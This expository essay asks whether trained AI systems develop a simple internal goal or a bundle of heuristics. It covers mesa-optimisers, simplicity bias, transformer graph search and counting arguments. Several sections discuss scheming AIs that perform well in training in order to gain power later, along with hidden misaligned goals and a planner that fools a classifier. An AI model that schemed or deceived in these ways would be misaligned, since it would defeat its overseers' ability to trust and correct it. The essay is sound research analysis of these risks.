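# Do highly capable trained AI systems end up with a simple internal goal or a collection of heuristics?

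## The two pictures of a capable trained system

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that turn an input, such as an image, a board position or a passage of text, into an output. Their behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training starts with roughly random parameters and adjusts them gradually so that the outputs do better on a measure the developers chose. When this works, the system plays a game or writes software well, but the developers often do not know how it does so. AI safety researchers disagree about what a highly capable system looks like inside. Some expect a compact internal representation of a goal, plus machinery for reaching it. Others expect a large collection of rules and drives that each apply only in certain contexts, however capable the system becomes.

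### What training scores and what it leaves open

In the simplest kind of training, developers supply the right answer for each example and adjust the network towards it. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no right answers. The system acts, a score called the reward comes back, and training makes behaviour that earned a high score more likely. The technical overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the loop down as follows. At each step *t* the system has an internal state *z*, which sums up what it has observed so far, and it picks an action *a* using its policy, π(*z*; θ), where θ stands for the parameters. The environment returns a new observation and a reward *r*. A learning algorithm 𝒜 then computes new parameters:

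θₜ = 𝒜(θₜ₋₁, aₜ, zₜ, rₜ)

The policy is the mapping from what the system observes to what it does. The same scheme applies to chatbots. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the language model as the policy and each candidate token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, while a separate reward model scores the response.

In this formalism the reward comes from the environment and depends on what the system does, so two networks that take the same actions in the same situations earn the same reward, whatever their internals. Some internal mechanisms are still easier for training to reach than others, and much of the theoretical argument is about which ones. RL researchers often call the reward function "the agent's goal". This is harmless as a description of the task, but it is misleading when applied to the trained network, because researchers dispute whether the network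 contains anything that corresponds to the reward function.

A maze makes this concrete. Suppose training puts a system into one small maze thousands of times, from different starting squares, and rewards it for reaching a piece of cheese that always lies in the top-right corner. One possible product of this training is a table with an entry for every square: here go left, there go up. Another is a handful of rules, such as "head for the corner" and "at a dead end, turn back". Rules like these are heuristics: they link features of a situation to an action without consulting any represented goal. A third product is a planner. It holds a map of the maze and a marker for the target, works out where several possible routes lead, and takes one that ends at the target. (Alignment researchers call a trained system that searches in this way a mesa-optimiser.)

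The three systems get the same score if they make the same move on every square, but their behavior can differ if somebody moves the cheese. The table still produces the old route, and the rules still lead to the corner. The planner goes to the cheese if its marker stands for cheese, but if its marker stands for the corner, it plans an efficient route to the corner, where there is no longer any cheese.

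Something close to this happened in an experiment that Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) discusses in *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop. A tiny network learned to navigate small virtual mazes in which the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right region. At least three aims would have scored perfectly in these mazes: get the cheese; go to the top-right region and, once there, get the cheese; or get the cheese if it is in the top right and otherwise avoid it. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it towards the corner, as the second aim predicts. Kokotajlo attributes this to the network's inductive biases, its built-in tendency to find some concepts easier to learn than others, and admits that predicting them is more an art than a science. The result shows which aim describes the behaviour, but not whether a planner with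 an odd target or a short list of rules produced it.

The problem is not limited to toy mazes. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) call it underspecification in *You Are What You Eat*. Many different parameter settings satisfy the training objective equally well, but some solve the problem in qualitatively different ways and so behave differently outside the training data. They note that interpretability researchers have found real algorithms inside networks, but they expect learned programs often to resemble "ensembles of partial programs and heuristics".

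### Three questions in one

The question of whether a trained system has a simple goal combines three questions: whether the system plans towards outcomes, whether what it seeks can be stated briefly, and whether it seeks the same thing in every context. In the full simple-goal picture all three answers are yes, and in the heuristics picture all three are no. There are six other combinations of answers, and some of them are ordinary.

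A thermostat has a fixed goal that can be stated in a few words, but it doesn't plan. A navigation program might compare thousands of routes using a learned formula that weighs fuel, tolls, noise, scenery and the driver's past choices. It plans, and it applies the same formula everywhere, but nobody could state its goal briefly.

Kokotajlo's example of a system that plans but has no constant aim is a person with two social circles, an activist group and a workplace, who fully adopts the aims of whichever group is present. While at work, this person passes up easy chances to help the activists that someone balancing the two sets of aims would notice. A company that maximises profit but would drop everything to help if a disaster struck in front of it has the same structure. If it were trading profit against relief, it would give part of its profits to relief work around the world, or draw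 up a disaster plan. Kokotajlo calls switching between aims an if-else compromise and balancing them a weighted compromise. The difference matters because a weighted compromise is still one aim, if a complicated one, whereas under an if-else compromise the aim changes with the situation.

A network whose behaviour has a short description may not plan, and a network that plans may not have a single goal. People arguing over the two pictures often treat evidence for one of these properties as evidence for another.

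### Goals and maps

The planner in the maze had two separable parts, a map and a target marker. The map is a world model, an internal representation of how the environment works and what actions lead to. A world model does not determine which outcome to seek. The target marker is a goal model, an internal representation of what to achieve that the system consults when it chooses actions and that would redirect its behaviour if changed.

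Cognitive science makes much the same distinction. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as representations that combine flexibly with knowledge about the world and with each other. For example, someone who wants to run a marathon without getting injured will start stretching after learning that it prevents injuries. Their behaviour changes because their beliefs have changed, even though their goal is the same. A habit doesn't combine with new knowledge in this way.

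Abel and Ho also show why stored behaviour is a poor substitute for goals. A rat might sometimes want a big cheese and a small blue one, and at other times the big cheese and a small pink one. The best path for each pair curves to a different side to collect the small cheese. If the rat averages the two paths, it may walk straight up the middle to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If it combines the two goals first and then works out a path, it collects all three. A system that has learned only the two paths has no goals to combine, so it can't work out this third path.

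The distinction also changes how to interpret failure. An agent can miss its target because it is pursuing a different goal or because it has false beliefs about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) illustrates this with agents that navigate a grid. An agent that never reaches its destination may still be acting sensibly, given mistaken beliefs about where the walls are. Behaviour alone does not show which explanation is right, so the paper also decodes the agent's beliefs from its internal activity and judges its moves against them.

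A network can also represent a goal that does not control its behavior. A company's mission statement, for example, is a represented goal, but Kokotajlo suggests that many companies in practice rule out options that plainly violate the mission and then choose the remaining option that brings the most profit or power. By the definition above, the mission is at most a small part of such a company's goal model, because rewriting it would do little to change what the company does.

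### Clean and messy goal-directedness

*“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, a section of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on AI systems that might fake good behaviour during training, gives the two pictures the names that many later writers use. A cleanly goal-directed system divides into a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which consists of its world model, reasoning and skills. If the goal in the slot changes, the whole engine smoothly pursues the new one. The formal counterpart in reinforcement learning is the goal-conditioned policy, π(*a*|*s*, *g*), which takes the goal *g* as an input separate from the situation *s*. Such a policy has a goal slot by design, but we can't assume that ordinary training produces one.

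In a messy system, goal-directedness comes from a tangle of locally triggered heuristics, impulses and desires that are hard to sort into final goals, instrumental goals, skills and beliefs. Carlsmith illustrates this with two applicants for a factory farm job who are equal in intelligence and stamina. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys the work. Bob would probably do the job worse, because he would hesitate at the cages and keep noticing the animals' distress. If people were clean systems, he could apply his abilities to the job and do it as well as Fred. But his compassion is partly a value and partly a way of noticing things, and he can't set aside one without the other.

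Carlsmith says he is not fully clear on the distinction himself. One of his worries is that all computation, even the cleanest planner, consists of small local steps that do not look goal-directed on their own. Finding heuristics at the lowest level of a network therefore doesn't show that the whole network is messy. The distinction depends on whether the goal can be separated from the rest of the network at some level of description.

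He places humans between the two pictures. People can reason their way through an unfamiliar task, often passably on the first attempt, which requires some general ability to work out how to achieve a goal. But they also reach for a cookie without deciding to. A bond trader with well-trained instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts would lead to bad trades in cryptocurrency.

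### The digger wasp

Carlsmith also calls the messy end of the scale "sphex-ish", after the digger wasp *Sphex*. In a story often told in cognitive science, the wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the threshold, goes in to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the threshold and inspects again, and she will do this forty times. Her behaviour looks like forethought but is a fixed routine. Douglas Hofstadter coined the adjective, and Daniel Dennett used the story for decades.

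The story is badly one-sided as a description of wasps. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. In the same passage, Fabre described another colony of the same species whose wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Later retellings left out the second colony. The most careful test Keijzer found was Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different positions in turn. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was probably adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards.

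Newer work on a related digger wasp, *Ammophila pubescens*, gives more evidence that the inspection serves a purpose. In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) offered caterpillars to wasps that were about to check on a growing larva, and 22 of 25 refused. When the offer came just after the check, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 wasps accepted. Jeremy Field's group at the University of Exeter found that digger wasp mothers keep track of up to nine nests at once and feed their young in order of age. Only 1.5% of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest. When the researchers swapped a mother's first caterpillar for a larger one, she waited longer before bringing more.

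A rule with a memory attached ("after seeing a healthy larva, accept food") would produce the caterpillar result, so none of this establishes that a wasp has a goal model. The corrected story is still more useful than the legend, because it shows a rigid step inside a flexible schedule in the same animal. An observer who ran only the cricket test, on the wrong colony, would badly underrate the wasp. An observer could just as easily overrate an AI system, because a few impressive feats of adaptation may hide a rigid routine that nobody has yet disturbed.

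### Planners with many drives

Real systems may well fall between the pure planner and the pure rulebook. One intermediate design is a capable planner with many competing drives, where the situation determines which drive directs the planning. Heuristics can also limit which options the planner considers. Kokotajlo describes an employee who sincerely believes in a cause but has learned, through years of small social penalties, not to think about whether the employer serves it. The employee's goal and ability to reason are intact, but the employee never applies them to that question.

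Goals may also hold steady only within a normal range of situations. Two friends who profess the same values can disagree sharply over a strange thought experiment in a philosophy class, and either might have answered differently after watching another film the night before. Kokotajlo thinks some advanced AI systems could be like this, consistent in familiar situations and unpredictable, though still highly competent, in very unfamiliar ones. He and two colleagues estimated how likely different elements were to feature prominently in the goals of the scenario's "Agent-3", an AI able to do the work of a research engineer. They gave if-else compromises 80%, 90% and 80%, and weighted compromises 40%, 90% and 80%. The three say they are extremely uncertain about these guesses. Still, they take the danger of misaligned goals very seriously and did not expect Agent-3 to have one simple goal.

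### What "the limit of competence" could mean

Claims about what training produces "in the limit" depend heavily on which limit the speaker has in mind.

"Highly capable" could mean getting a perfect score in training. The question then has no general answer, because a big enough lookup table and a planner can both get a perfect score in any finite maze. It could also mean superhuman performance in one domain. Training then pushes the system to be flexible, but only within that domain. Carlsmith's example is AlphaStar, a system trained to play the strategy game StarCraft. It adapts to many kinds of variation in ways that reliably lead to winning, but it remains brittle when faced with others.

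It could also mean success on any new task, which is much more demanding. *Reinforcement Learning* separates generalising across the states of one environment from generalising across environments, and a table for one maze has no entries for the next. Carlsmith counts this sort of generality among the strongest reasons to expect systems that are not sphex-ish, because explicit reasoning about means and ends can handle new obstacles where brittle local rules fail.

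However, that argument supports a system that can be given different goals more than it supports one with a fixed goal. An ideal goal-conditioned policy would succeed at every goal *g* it was given and would have no aim of its own beyond that. General competence therefore makes it more likely that the answer to the planning question is yes, but it leaves the other two questions more open than people on either side tend to assume.

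### How each would fail

The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of system would fail in different ways. A planner with a single mistaken goal would pursue it with all its competence in every situation, including those its developers never tested. It might also behave perfectly for as long as good behaviour served that goal. A collection of habits would fail only in some situations, where two habits conflicted or one was triggered outside the setting that shaped it. Those failures would be harder to predict individually, but less likely to add up to a sustained pursuit of one goal.

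The two pictures also differ in how a system could be repaired. A clean system has, in principle, one place to fix. Carlsmith argues that training could not give a messy system a new goal through a tiny adjustment and immediately have its old skills serve that goal, because training would also have to reshape the system's tastes, habits and patterns of attention. That makes it harder for a hidden agenda to appear suddenly, and presumably also harder for developers to remove a bad one. Messy systems can still be unsafe. Humans are messy by this standard, and many have sought and gained power.

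## The argument that a short program beats a long list of rules

The best-known reason to expect planners is that training may favour shorter programs. Writing down every rule that a capable system needs could take a huge number of bits, while a procedure that works out what to do in each situation might take far fewer. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave this argument its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and introduced the term mesa-optimiser. A system counts as a mesa-optimiser only if it does the searching itself, using an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap doesn't count, because its designer did the searching that led to a cap that keeps water in.

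### The steps of the argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On varied tasks, good performance needs a complex policy, which would take a great many rules to write out.
2. A search procedure plus an objective can generate the same policy from a much shorter description.
3. Among learned algorithms that perform equally well, training favours the less complex.
4. So training on varied tasks tends to produce mesa-optimisers.

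The first premise is false for some tasks. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a search procedure would save nothing. Chess has far more positions than any rulebook could list, but the same strategy of looking ahead through possible moves, guided by some heuristics, works in all of them.

Hubinger and colleagues add a small model of why variety matters. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training has *P* bits to spend, and the environment contains *N* situations that each need a completely different policy. Training can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a search procedure, which then contributes *x* bits in whatever situation the system meets. It spreads the remainder over all *N* situations, so each one receives

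(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits. Suppose that each bit of search costs *c* bits of training effort, so that *f*(*x*) = *cx*. The total is then *P*/*N* + *x*(1 − *c*/*N*), which grows with *x* only if *N* is larger than *c*. With few situations, training does best to put everything into tuned rules. With many, it does best to build as much search as it can.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that every situation needs its own policy. If a thousand situations reward the same habit, *N* is effectively one.

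The same paper also gives a reason to expect heuristics instead. Developers often spend far more computation on training a model than on running it. Hubinger and colleagues thought that training would then generally do most of the optimisation and leave behind "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". They thought this approach stops working in chess, Go and shogi, because the best programs for those games relied on hand-coded search. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, doubted this and expected a large enough bundle of learned heuristics to play chess well.

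### The maze in bits

The second premise is about description length, the number of bits needed to specify a program. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states formally that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have a description of *k* bits or fewer. Because so few predictors have short descriptions, a short rule that fits a lot of data is unlikely to fit it by luck.

The maze from the previous section shows when a planner is shorter than a table of moves. Suppose the maze has *n* cells and four possible moves from each, so storing one move takes 2 bits. A table that covers every combination of starting cell and target has *n*² entries and takes 2*n*² bits. A planner needs a search procedure, assumed here to take 2,000 bits, and a map that uses one bit per cell to mark wall or floor, for a total of 2,000 + *n* bits. If the target never changes, the table needs only one entry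 per cell, or 2*n* bits.

| Cells | Table, any target | Table, one fixed target | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 512 bits | 32 bits | 2,016 bits |
| 32 | 2,048 bits | 64 bits | 2,032 bits |
| 100 | 20,000 bits | 200 bits | 2,100 bits |
| 2,000 | 8,000,000 bits | 4,000 bits | 4,000 bits |

When the target varies, the planner becomes shorter than the table at about 32 cells. When the target is fixed, the two are the same length only once the maze reaches 2,000 cells. The planner must also store the fixed target, but this adds only about 11 bits. In a 100-cell maze, the planner is a tenth of the table's length when the target varies and ten times its length when the target is fixed. This difference comes from the number of tasks, since the maze is the same and the routes are equally long and winding in both cases.

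Adding mazes has the same effect as adding targets. If the system sees a map of each new maze on entering it, the planner doesn't need to store any maps and stays at 2,000 bits. Tables for 100-cell mazes with one target take 200 bits each, so the planner is shorter from the eleventh maze on. The argument therefore depends much more on the variety of tasks than on their difficulty. However, Hubinger and colleagues say that a single maze could be enough to produce a general maze-solver if it were long and complicated and the pressure to keep the program short were strong. With the numbers used here, that maze would need thousands of cells.

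The 2,000 bits are a guess, but the varied case doesn't depend much on it. If the search procedure were ten times as long, the crossing would move only from 32 cells to about 100 in the varied case, but to 20,000 in the fixed-target case.

The maze example makes the planner look better than it should, for two reasons. First, a table is the most wasteful way to store behaviour. A rule such as "step towards the target, and follow the wall if something blocks the way" is far shorter and gets through many mazes tolerably well. Second, the map of a maze takes up unusually little space, whereas in most of the world the map would be the largest part of the planner. A planner with a bad map may be short, but it won't perform well. Another commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* objected that search generalises well only if the system can accurately work out its options, their consequences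 and how good those consequences are.

### The cost of thinking time

The bit count also leaves out running time. To choose one move in a 100-cell maze, a simple planner may have to visit every cell and check its four neighbours. That takes up to 400 checks, while the table needs one lookup.

How much this matters depends on how training penalizes running time. If each doubling of running time counted the same as one extra bit of code, 400 checks would add fewer than nine bits and the crossing points would hardly move. But if the system had to answer within 50 steps, this planner would be too slow, however short its code.

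Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected a bias towards short descriptions to favour mesa-optimisers and a bias towards speed to work against them. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from 2022, argues that modern training is closer to the case with the hard limit on computation. Human programmers often look for the shortest program that solves a problem because their own time is scarce. Training adjusts a computation of fixed size, and any part used for searching can't be used for a better direct policy. The essay's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. This may be the shortest sorting program, but it is too slow to be useful. The essay makes an exception for domains like randomised mazes, where there are few regularities for heuristics to exploit.

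John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that good general search rarely works by listing options and scoring each one. People who solve hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, and general-purpose shortcuts can greatly reduce the computation that search needs. If he is right, an efficient planner would contain many heuristics and still be a planner, as long as it used them to compare outcomes against a goal.

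Even a strong bias towards speed might not rule out search. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger considers a system that must solve many different learning problems, such as classifying images from a fresh set of examples each time. A lookup table grows with every problem added, while a learning algorithm doesn't, so at some point the smallest circuit should contain a learning algorithm, which is itself a kind of search. Rohin Shah objected that people use machine learning because they don't know the good heuristics in advance, and that the fastest program might just have those heuristics built in.

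### Loops and layers

The third premise requires training to favour programs that are short in some sense. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of a network's algorithm when written in a language like Python from the number of parameters the network uses to run it. The maze calculation used the first measure, but training can only act on something like the second.

A planner that is short in Python loses most of that brevity in a feedforward network, because the network can't loop. A Python programmer writes the search step once and tells the computer to repeat it. In a feedforward network, information passes through each layer once, and each layer has its own parameters. Repeating the step fifty times therefore takes fifty copies of it in fifty layers, and training has to produce each copy separately. Recurrent networks avoid this by applying the same parameters repeatedly. Language models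 can also reuse parameters this way to some extent, by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that this kind of memory would make mesa-optimisers more likely.

However, a network may not need many copies. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) examined transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, that had learned to find paths through graphs. A graph is a set of points joined by links, such as a maze. For each point, the network stored the set of points reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets, so the distance covered grew exponentially with the number of layers. In the construction from *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), each extra layer of this kind doubles that distance. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proved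 that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can work out which points are connected in graphs up to 3ᴸ steps across, which is 81 steps for four layers.

A fairly shallow network has room for the core of a route planner, but training may not find it. Ye and colleagues showed that graphs within the network's capacity push training towards the exact algorithm, while larger graphs push it towards a crude heuristic based on how many links each point has. When they removed the oversized graphs from the training data, the networks learned the algorithm. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, the right training data also produced real search, but the models struggled with larger graphs regardless of model size. These results complicate the maze calculation, in which a bigger maze always helped the planner, because making a task harder seems to favour heuristics once the network can't solve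 it exactly.

### What measurements of simplicity bias show

A network with a trillion parameters takes up the same space on disk whether it contains a planner or a lookup table, so any pressure towards shorter algorithms must be indirect. The route Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses that earn reward. Another is that a simple algorithm leaves many parameters free to vary, so more parameter settings implement it and training is more likely to find one of them.

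Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported evidence for the second route in 2018, and Mingard, Rees and colleagues extended it in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023). They studied functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. They set a small network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity, *K*, from how much a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs.

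The probability that a random network computed a particular function of complexity *K* fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, while the number of such functions grows roughly as 2ᴷ. These effects cancel, so random networks were about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. This balance was easily upset when the team weakened the bias toward simple functions by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but networks trained on half of the inputs now did much worse on the other half when the target was simple.

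This is good evidence that networks have a strong simplicity bias, but only weak evidence about whether they become planners. *K* measures the complexity of what a network does, so a planner and a complete table that make the same moves have the same *K*. The bias can explain why a network would act sensibly on squares it never met in training, but we can't infer from it whether the network does so by planning. The networks were also small, and Mingard and colleagues think much of the progress in models like GPT-4 comes from biases well beyond simplicity.

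A function can also be short in code without being simple for a network. A single line of code can check whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones. But flipping any one bit changes the answer, and transformers struggle to learn functions this sensitive, as *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a related finding that transformers' simplicity bias is so extreme that they fail on some noisy data sets of this type. By contrast, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes work in which transformers learned the shortest RASP program that fitted the training data. RASP is a programming language designed around the operations transformers perform. The third premise therefore looks most plausible as the claim that training favours programs that are short in the network's own terms. Planning may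 not be especially short in those terms, because one new gap in a distant wall can reverse the best first move, and transformers have trouble learning functions that are this sensitive.

The amount of training data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were choosing the model *p* with the lowest total cost,

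*L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*)

where *L* is the model's description length, *N* is now the number of training examples, and *D* is the number of extra bits per example that the model's imperfect predictions cost. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. In another version, the images carried watermarks that gave better clues, but only to a network that had memorised many arbitrary patterns. The theory predicts that networks use colour when data are scarce and switch to the digit's shape when there is more. In the watermark version, it predicts a switch from shape to memorised watermarks. The networks' choices followed the predicted course.

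The argument for short programs is weaker when applied to what training produces in the limit, because more data makes length matter less compared with accuracy. Suppose a collection of heuristics takes a million more bits to describe than a planner, but needs a thousandth of a bit less to encode each training example. After a billion examples the two totals are equal, and beyond that the heuristics give the shorter total description. With enough data, the planner wins only if it is at least as accurate as the heuristics within the computation available.

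More varied training tasks can favour the short program again, because they make the list of rules longer. Experiments on in-context learning, in which a model sees a few worked examples of a task and must continue the pattern, show this. A network can memorise the tasks it trained on or learn a general method for working out a new task. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the outcome as a trade-off between error and complexity. With few tasks, a network may generalise at first and then drift towards memorising, which gives lower error on the training data. With many tasks, memorising becomes so complex that this drift happens much later. In one set of runs in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), error on new tasks rose during training when there were 10 training tasks and fell steadily when there were 100. These results support the first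 premise and part of the third. But the general method in these experiments infers a pattern and doesn't plan towards a goal, so the results don't show that training favours mesa-optimisers. Fine-tuning experiments test more directly whether general solutions are easier to learn.

### Does a short planner have a short goal?

Even if training does produce a planner, the argument from length gives little evidence about which goal, if any, the system would keep. Like the earlier argument from general competence, it favours a planner that can take on many goals, because the planner did best in the maze when each task supplied its own target.

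Carlsmith estimates that the same pressure for shortness would give a simple goal little advantage over a more complex one. A capable system already needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand the world, so its goal only has to point to one of them. If it has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, then 50 bits are enough to pick out any one. At one parameter per bit, the simplest possible goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He offers this as a rough intuition and expects a careful version to be tricky.

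Strong selection for simple goals could have strange results. Carlsmith imagines that "maximise hydrogen" happens to be the simplest long-term goal for a system with a detailed world model. Training that was entirely about gold coins could then produce a hydrogen-maximiser. He is sceptical of this, and most stories about misaligned AI systems involve goals more closely connected to training.

A short description of a goal also doesn't make the goal constant. "Go to whatever the sign at the entrance names" is a short rule that sets a different target in every maze. And a planner with a short, constant objective may not pursue it in a recognisable way. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice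 lawsuit. Given enough plans, the system would probably find ones that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would not blackmail the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits. Their example is a crude form of search, but it shows that behaviour depends on which plans a system considers as well as on how it scores them.

### Counting the possible goals

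Another way to predict a system's goal is to compare how many goals of each kind would lead to good performance in training. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith applies this argument to schemers, AI systems that perform well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this strategy, while a system that performs well for other reasons needs a much more specific goal. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to find a schemer. Carlsmith's own estimate of the probability of scheming was about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human system that was trained with standard methods on varied, long real-world tasks and was already goal-directed and aware of its situation.

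Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and the number of functions that get those 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to the other problems, yet the network generalised. Networks can represent the bad functions too, so an inability to do so does not explain the result. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. The parameter values of these networks were often close to those of networks that generalised well.

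Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. The result then depends on how one divides them up. A May 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The probability is a third, a half or a quarter, depending on whether one randomly chooses the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre along a radius, or its midpoint.

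Carlsmith replied that he puts more weight on a looser version of the argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until somebody gives a reason to think training avoids it. He compares this to guessing that Bob ate Chinese food in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Learning that Bob went golfing last week, even though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, shouldn't change that guess much. If the success of neural networks shows that training favours some property, he argues, critics need to identify the property and show that schemers lack it. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but schemers might have simple goals.

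This reply is fair, but the looser argument weakens as we learn more about training. Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay proposed a better way to count, which gives simpler possibilities more weight. That removes the false prediction about addition, since functions that generalise are simpler than those that go wrong on new problems. For goals, though, it leads back to Carlsmith's 50 parameters. If pointing to one concept takes about as many parameters as pointing to another, the weighting gives neither the intended goal nor an unusually simple one much of an advantage.

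Counting goals also assumes that the system has a goal slot to fill. Belrose and Pope think this is unlikely, because a system with a fully separate slot would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case it is useful for another, and give up shortcuts that work for only one goal. This is a good objection for a system trained on one kind of task, and it matches the fixed-target column of the maze table. It is weaker for a system trained to carry out thousands of different instructions, which has to be able to take on new goals anyway.

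## The argument that general competence requires pursuing goals

The second main argument for goal models is based on what long, unfamiliar tasks require, and doesn't depend on whether training favours short programs. A system doing a year of engineering work can't have stored the right response to every situation, because many of the situations will be new. If it finishes the work anyway, something must have kept its steps directed at the outcome.

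### Staying on course

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a strong version of this argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Language models at the time did badly at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares argues that these are more or less the same fact. Any long plan meets obstacles, and a system that switched to a new aim at each one would rarely finish the task. A system that succeeds must therefore keep redirecting itself towards some target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about the system's internal states. In an illustration he borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky, we wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and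 plugged itself in.

Recovering from errors matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and never recovers. It will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. If it instead recovers 99 times out of 100, its success rate on the longer task rises to about 90%. Training on long tasks therefore strongly rewards recovery.

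But a system can sometimes recover from an obstacle without a model of its goal. When a program crashes and prints an error message, the rule "fix the line named in the message" often works, even if the system has no model of what the program is for. The argument is strong only for obstacles where the right response depends on the goal, such as a closed road, since the right detour depends on the destination.

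The goal can also be stored outside the network. A software agent can reread the user's request, its own to-do list and the tests that still fail. Critics of Soares's essay imagined a language model that suggests ways to get X given the latest obstacles, connected to tools that carry out its suggestions. By his definition the whole system wants X, but X came from the prompt, and the same model would pursue the opposite just as readily if prompted to. A defender of the essay replied that such a system would be very safe and would still count as wanting things. This seems right, but it means that a system can want things in Soares's sense without any lasting goal in the network.

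Developers now train models directly on long tasks, using reinforcement learning on problems whose final result a program can check. A reviewer of Soares's essay pointed out that a safety researcher may be relieved that language models don't doggedly pursue distant goals, while an investor is disappointed that they can't run a company. Both are reacting to the same limitation, which companies are working hard to remove.

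*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) offers a little evidence that overcoming obstacles is a large part of the skill. The paper proposes that long tasks depend on persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and tests these abilities with simple artificial problems. Scores on one adaptability test, adapted from developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. However, stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so a high correlation doesn't show that adaptability causes the higher SWE-bench scores.

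Soares adds that a system may steer towards a different target from the one its developers trained it for. He expects "a tangled web of correlates" of the intended goal, so even this leading advocate of the argument doesn't predict a simple goal. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* goes further, arguing that reward selects for competence but not for any particular goal, because almost any long-term goal would lead a capable system to perform well in training, as with Carlsmith's schemers. This argument applies only to systems that already have goals and know how training works, so it can't explain how the first goals arise.

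### Paying to go in circles

Yudkowsky's own argument relies more on coherence, meaning that an agent's choices fit together well enough not to defeat its own purposes. The standard example of incoherence is the money pump.

Suppose a trader prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap she likes. She starts with A and $10. She pays $1 to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She agreed to every trade, but she now has A again and only $7, and each further cycle would cost her another $3. If she had instead ranked A first, B second and C third, she would have refused the first swap.

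Yudkowsky argues that strong optimisation removes this kind of waste whenever it is easy to detect. Natural selection will penalise going in circles, as will training that grades an agent on what it ends up with. He thinks this is why animals mostly behave in daily life as if they had ranked desires.

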